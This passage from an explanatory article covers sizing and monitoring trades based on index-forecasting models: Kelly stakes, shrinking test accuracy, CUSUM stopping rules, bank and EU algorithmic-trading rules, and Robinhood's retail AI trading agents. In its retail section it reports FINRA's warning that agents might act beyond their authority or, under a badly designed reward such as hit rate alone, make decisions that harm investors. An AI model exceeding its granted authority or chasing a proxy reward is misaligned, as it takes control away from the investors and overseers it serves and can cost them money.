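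Abstaining can mean keeping the usual holding instead of moving to cash. Someone who normally owns the index gives up its average gain by selling on every uncertain day. For that investor, it usually makes more sense to change the holding only when the expected gain from acting on the forecast exceeds the cost of trading.

### How much to stake

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, showed in 1956 how to choose the stake that makes capital grow fastest over many bets. Suppose a bet pays as much as it risks, and the bettor wins with probability p. Staking a fraction f of capital gives an average growth, in logarithms, of

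p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f).

For even-money bets, capital grows fastest over time when the fraction staked is f = 2p − 1, where p is the model's accuracy. With 52% accuracy, the best stake is 4% of capital. A trader who believes the accuracy is 56% stakes 12%, three times the best stake, and loses money over time even though the model predicts better than chance.

| Believed accuracy | Stake | Average growth per bet if the truth is 52% | Typical result after 252 bets |
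|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | +0.06% | +16% |
| 52% | 4% | +0.08% | +22% |
| 54% | 8% | 0.00% | 0% |
| 56% | 12% | −0.24% | −46% |
| 60% | 20% | −1.23% | −95% |

Staking too much does more harm than staking too little. Staking half the right amount loses only a quarter of the growth, but staking double loses all of it, because expected return rises in proportion to the stake while the damage from volatility rises with its square.

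An index trade is not an all-or-nothing bet, because the market rarely moves more than a few percent in a day. The equivalent rule sets the position, as a multiple of capital, to

expected return / variance of returns.

At 52% accuracy and 1% daily volatility, the expected return in the predicted direction is 0.032%, so the rule gives a position of 3.2 times capital. At 56%, it gives 9.6 times capital, and a single move of 10.4% in the wrong direction would lose all of the trader's capital. The S&P 500 fell by about 20% on 19 October 1987. The rule for index trades uses only the average and variance of returns, so it does not account for such days, and even 3.2 times capital is more than most traders should accept.

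The accuracy in these formulas should be an estimate that allows for luck, not the raw score from a test. Suppose a trader believes, before testing, that models of this kind have true accuracies spread around 50% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The test then has a standard error of s points. The best estimate keeps only a share 1/(1 + s²) of the observed margin over 50%. For a model that scores 54%:

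| Length of test | Best estimate of accuracy | Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| 252 days | 50.4% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 days | 51.1% | 2.3% |
| 4,000 days | 52.5% | 4.9% |

Someone who took the 54% at face value would stake 8% in every case. After one year, the best estimate of the model's accuracy is about equal to the break-even accuracy for index futures that are cheap to trade, so there would be little reason to trade yet. After 1,000 days, a small position makes sense, and it can grow as the record gets longer.

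The result depends on the trader's starting belief, which is partly a judgement. Someone who thinks accuracies of 53% are common would stake more. The calculation also assumes a single model and a clean test, so a model picked as the best of many needs a further reduction. Because overestimates do more harm than underestimates, it is sensible to stake half the calculated amount or less, and staking half also halves the volatility.

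### When to stop

If a model's accuracy falls from 52% to 50%, the drop will take years to show in its hit rate. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is a simple way to watch for it. The trader starts a score at zero, adds 1.02 after each wrong call and subtracts 0.98 after each right one, never letting it fall below zero. When the score reaches a set threshold, the trader stops using the model.

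At 52% accuracy, the score tends to fall by 0.02 a day, and at 50% it tends to rise by 0.02. If d is this average daily change and h is the threshold plus about one, to allow for the size of the steps, the average time to an alarm is approximately

(e^(−2dh) + 2dh − 1) / (2d²) days.

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm at 52% | Average delay after accuracy falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 years | 1.3 years |
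| 37 | 10 years | 3.7 years |
| 50 | 23 years | 5.8 years |

The delays assume that the score is at zero when the model loses its skill. With a threshold of 37, the trader would keep using a useless model for about 920 days. If futures cost 1.25 basis points per round trip and the call changes every second day, costs over those 920 days would total about 6% of the position. The larger danger is luck, which would typically move the result by 30% of the position in either direction over the same period, with no reward for taking that risk. If the pattern reversed and accuracy fell to 48%, the alarm would come after about two years.

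Some other problems appear much sooner. The trader can compare actual trading costs with the assumed ones after every trade. Checking the inputs can reveal a broken data feed on the first day and, over a few weeks, show that volatility or the price level has moved outside the range in the training data. The backtest is then a weaker guide, though the model may still work.

Tracking the spread of the forecasts can also reveal problems. With 60 forecasts that are roughly independent from day to day, the estimate of their standard deviation has a standard error of about 9%, so a fall by half would be obvious within three months. A sudden fall might mean that an input has stopped updating, and a large increase might mean that the inputs have taken values that were not in the training data. But a change in the relation between inputs and returns, as when the daily correlation in stock indexes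 turned negative, can leave the inputs and forecasts looking normal and would then show only in the trading results.

A loss limit protects capital but is a poor test of a model's skill. Suppose a trader holds a position equal to their capital and stops after losing 20% of the starting amount. Over four years, before costs and ignoring compounding, this limit would stop a model with no skill about 53% of the time and a model that is right on 52% of days about 24% of the time. The trader should therefore base the limit on how much they can afford to lose, and not treat reaching it as proof that the model has failed.

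A model retrained after an alarm is a new model. It should go through the earlier stages again, and its developer should add it to the count of models tried. Otherwise a trader can keep replacing failed models without recording the failures.

### Rules for banks and trading firms

The main guidance on models for US banks used to be a 2011 Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

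Its principles fit the stages above quite closely. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If they urgently need it sooner, sound practice includes limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Experts who are independent enough to object should challenge the model's assumptions, and the bank should keep comparing its output with what happened. The same applies to a model bought from a vendor, even one who won't reveal the code or data.

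The guidance covers statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to an LSTM that predicts tomorrow's direction but not to a language model that reads the forecast and places trades. A time-series foundation model such as Chronos is harder to classify, because it works much like a language model but produces numerical forecasts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). It also withdrew its older handbook on the subject and said it plans to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI.

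On 4 November, the OCC (2026) added a framework for examiners that applies more to generative and agentic systems. It uses "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The framework ties the strength of controls to the harm a failure could cause, not to how sophisticated the system is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a logistic regression that trades automatically may need stronger controls than a large network whose forecasts a person only reads. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks.

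Investment firms that use algorithmic trading in the EU must follow Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and detailed technical standards (Mondaq, *MiFID Monitor Q1 2026*, 2026). Those standards require firms to limit the price, value and volume of their orders before sending them, and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a non-binding briefing to help national authorities apply these rules consistently. As JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains, trading can count as algorithmic even when people intervene, if an algorithm sets any parameter of the order other than where to send it. An investment firm whose model sets the size of an index trade could therefore fall under the rules even if an employee approves the trade. The law and the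 standards don't mention AI explicitly, but Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* notes that supervisors expect firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments.

None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy. A firm could follow all the EU controls while trading on a model with no skill, because those controls exist mainly to prevent errors and disorderly markets. The US guidance comes closer to testing the forecasts, but each bank still decides what performance is good enough.

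### Retail trading agents and marketing claims

Ordinary investors, not only banks and funds, can now use AI trading tools. In September, Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that Robinhood, a US broker, would give all of its roughly 29 million customers access to agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Customers can instruct an agent in plain English, for example to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. Customers had already opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version. Other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, let customers connect their own agents.

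Robinhood gives each AI agent a separate account. Customers can limit how much it trades and require approval before each transaction. These controls limit the damage from a mistake, but they don't give the agent an edge. Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) points out that most people who actively trade individual stocks lose money or underperform.

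Running costs also matter for small accounts. With $2,000 invested and 1% daily volatility, a model that is right 52% of the time would earn about 64 cents a day before costs, so an agent that costs that much a day to run would use up the whole gain. Robinhood offers one of the cheaper models free until the end of 2026 and charges for the others by usage. Its executives expect the cost of most transactions to be negligible, but Roberts notes that this may not hold for strategies that require a lot of research.

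If many agents use the same few models, they may also try to buy or sell at the same time. Roberts raises this as a hypothetical risk, and the quant funds' losses in August 2007 show how similar positions can hurt everyone who holds them. It is unclear who would be legally responsible for an agent's mistakes. Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice.

FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, published its observations on AI agents in January 2026. One risk it identified was that agents might act beyond their intended authority, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA also warned that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. Rewarding an agent only for its hit rate would be an example, since a high hit rate doesn't guarantee a profit. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe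 SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democratic members of a House committee have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for its position on agentic trading and investment advice.

Regulators have also acted against exaggerated claims. In March 2024, the SEC penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false or misleading statements about their use of AI. Delphia, which paid $225,000, had misstated how it used its clients' data. Global Predictions, which paid $175,000, had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. In January 2024, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned the public that AI can't predict the future or sudden market changes, and that promises of high or guaranteed returns from trading bots are a sign of fraud.

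These two SEC cases concerned what the firms said about their technology. A developer can mislead buyers just as badly by reporting a true figure, such as 60% accuracy, without saying that it came from the best of 35 models.

### What a developer should disclose

- The exact move the model predicts, when it makes the forecast, and the price at which the backtest assumes a trade.
- The test dates, the number of days and the share of up days.
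- The accuracy with its confidence interval, and the edge over the best fixed rule on the same days.
- Every model, setting and threshold tried, and the data used to choose between them.
- The last date in the training data, including any pretraining data.
- The stated probabilities compared with actual frequencies, and the Brier score compared with that of a constant forecast.
- The share of days on which the model trades, and when the developer fixed the rule for abstaining.
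- Returns before and after costs, with the assumed cost per trade and how often the position changes.
- Live results from the first day, separate from the backtest and including versions since withdrawn.
- The position size, the largest loss so far and the conditions for stopping.
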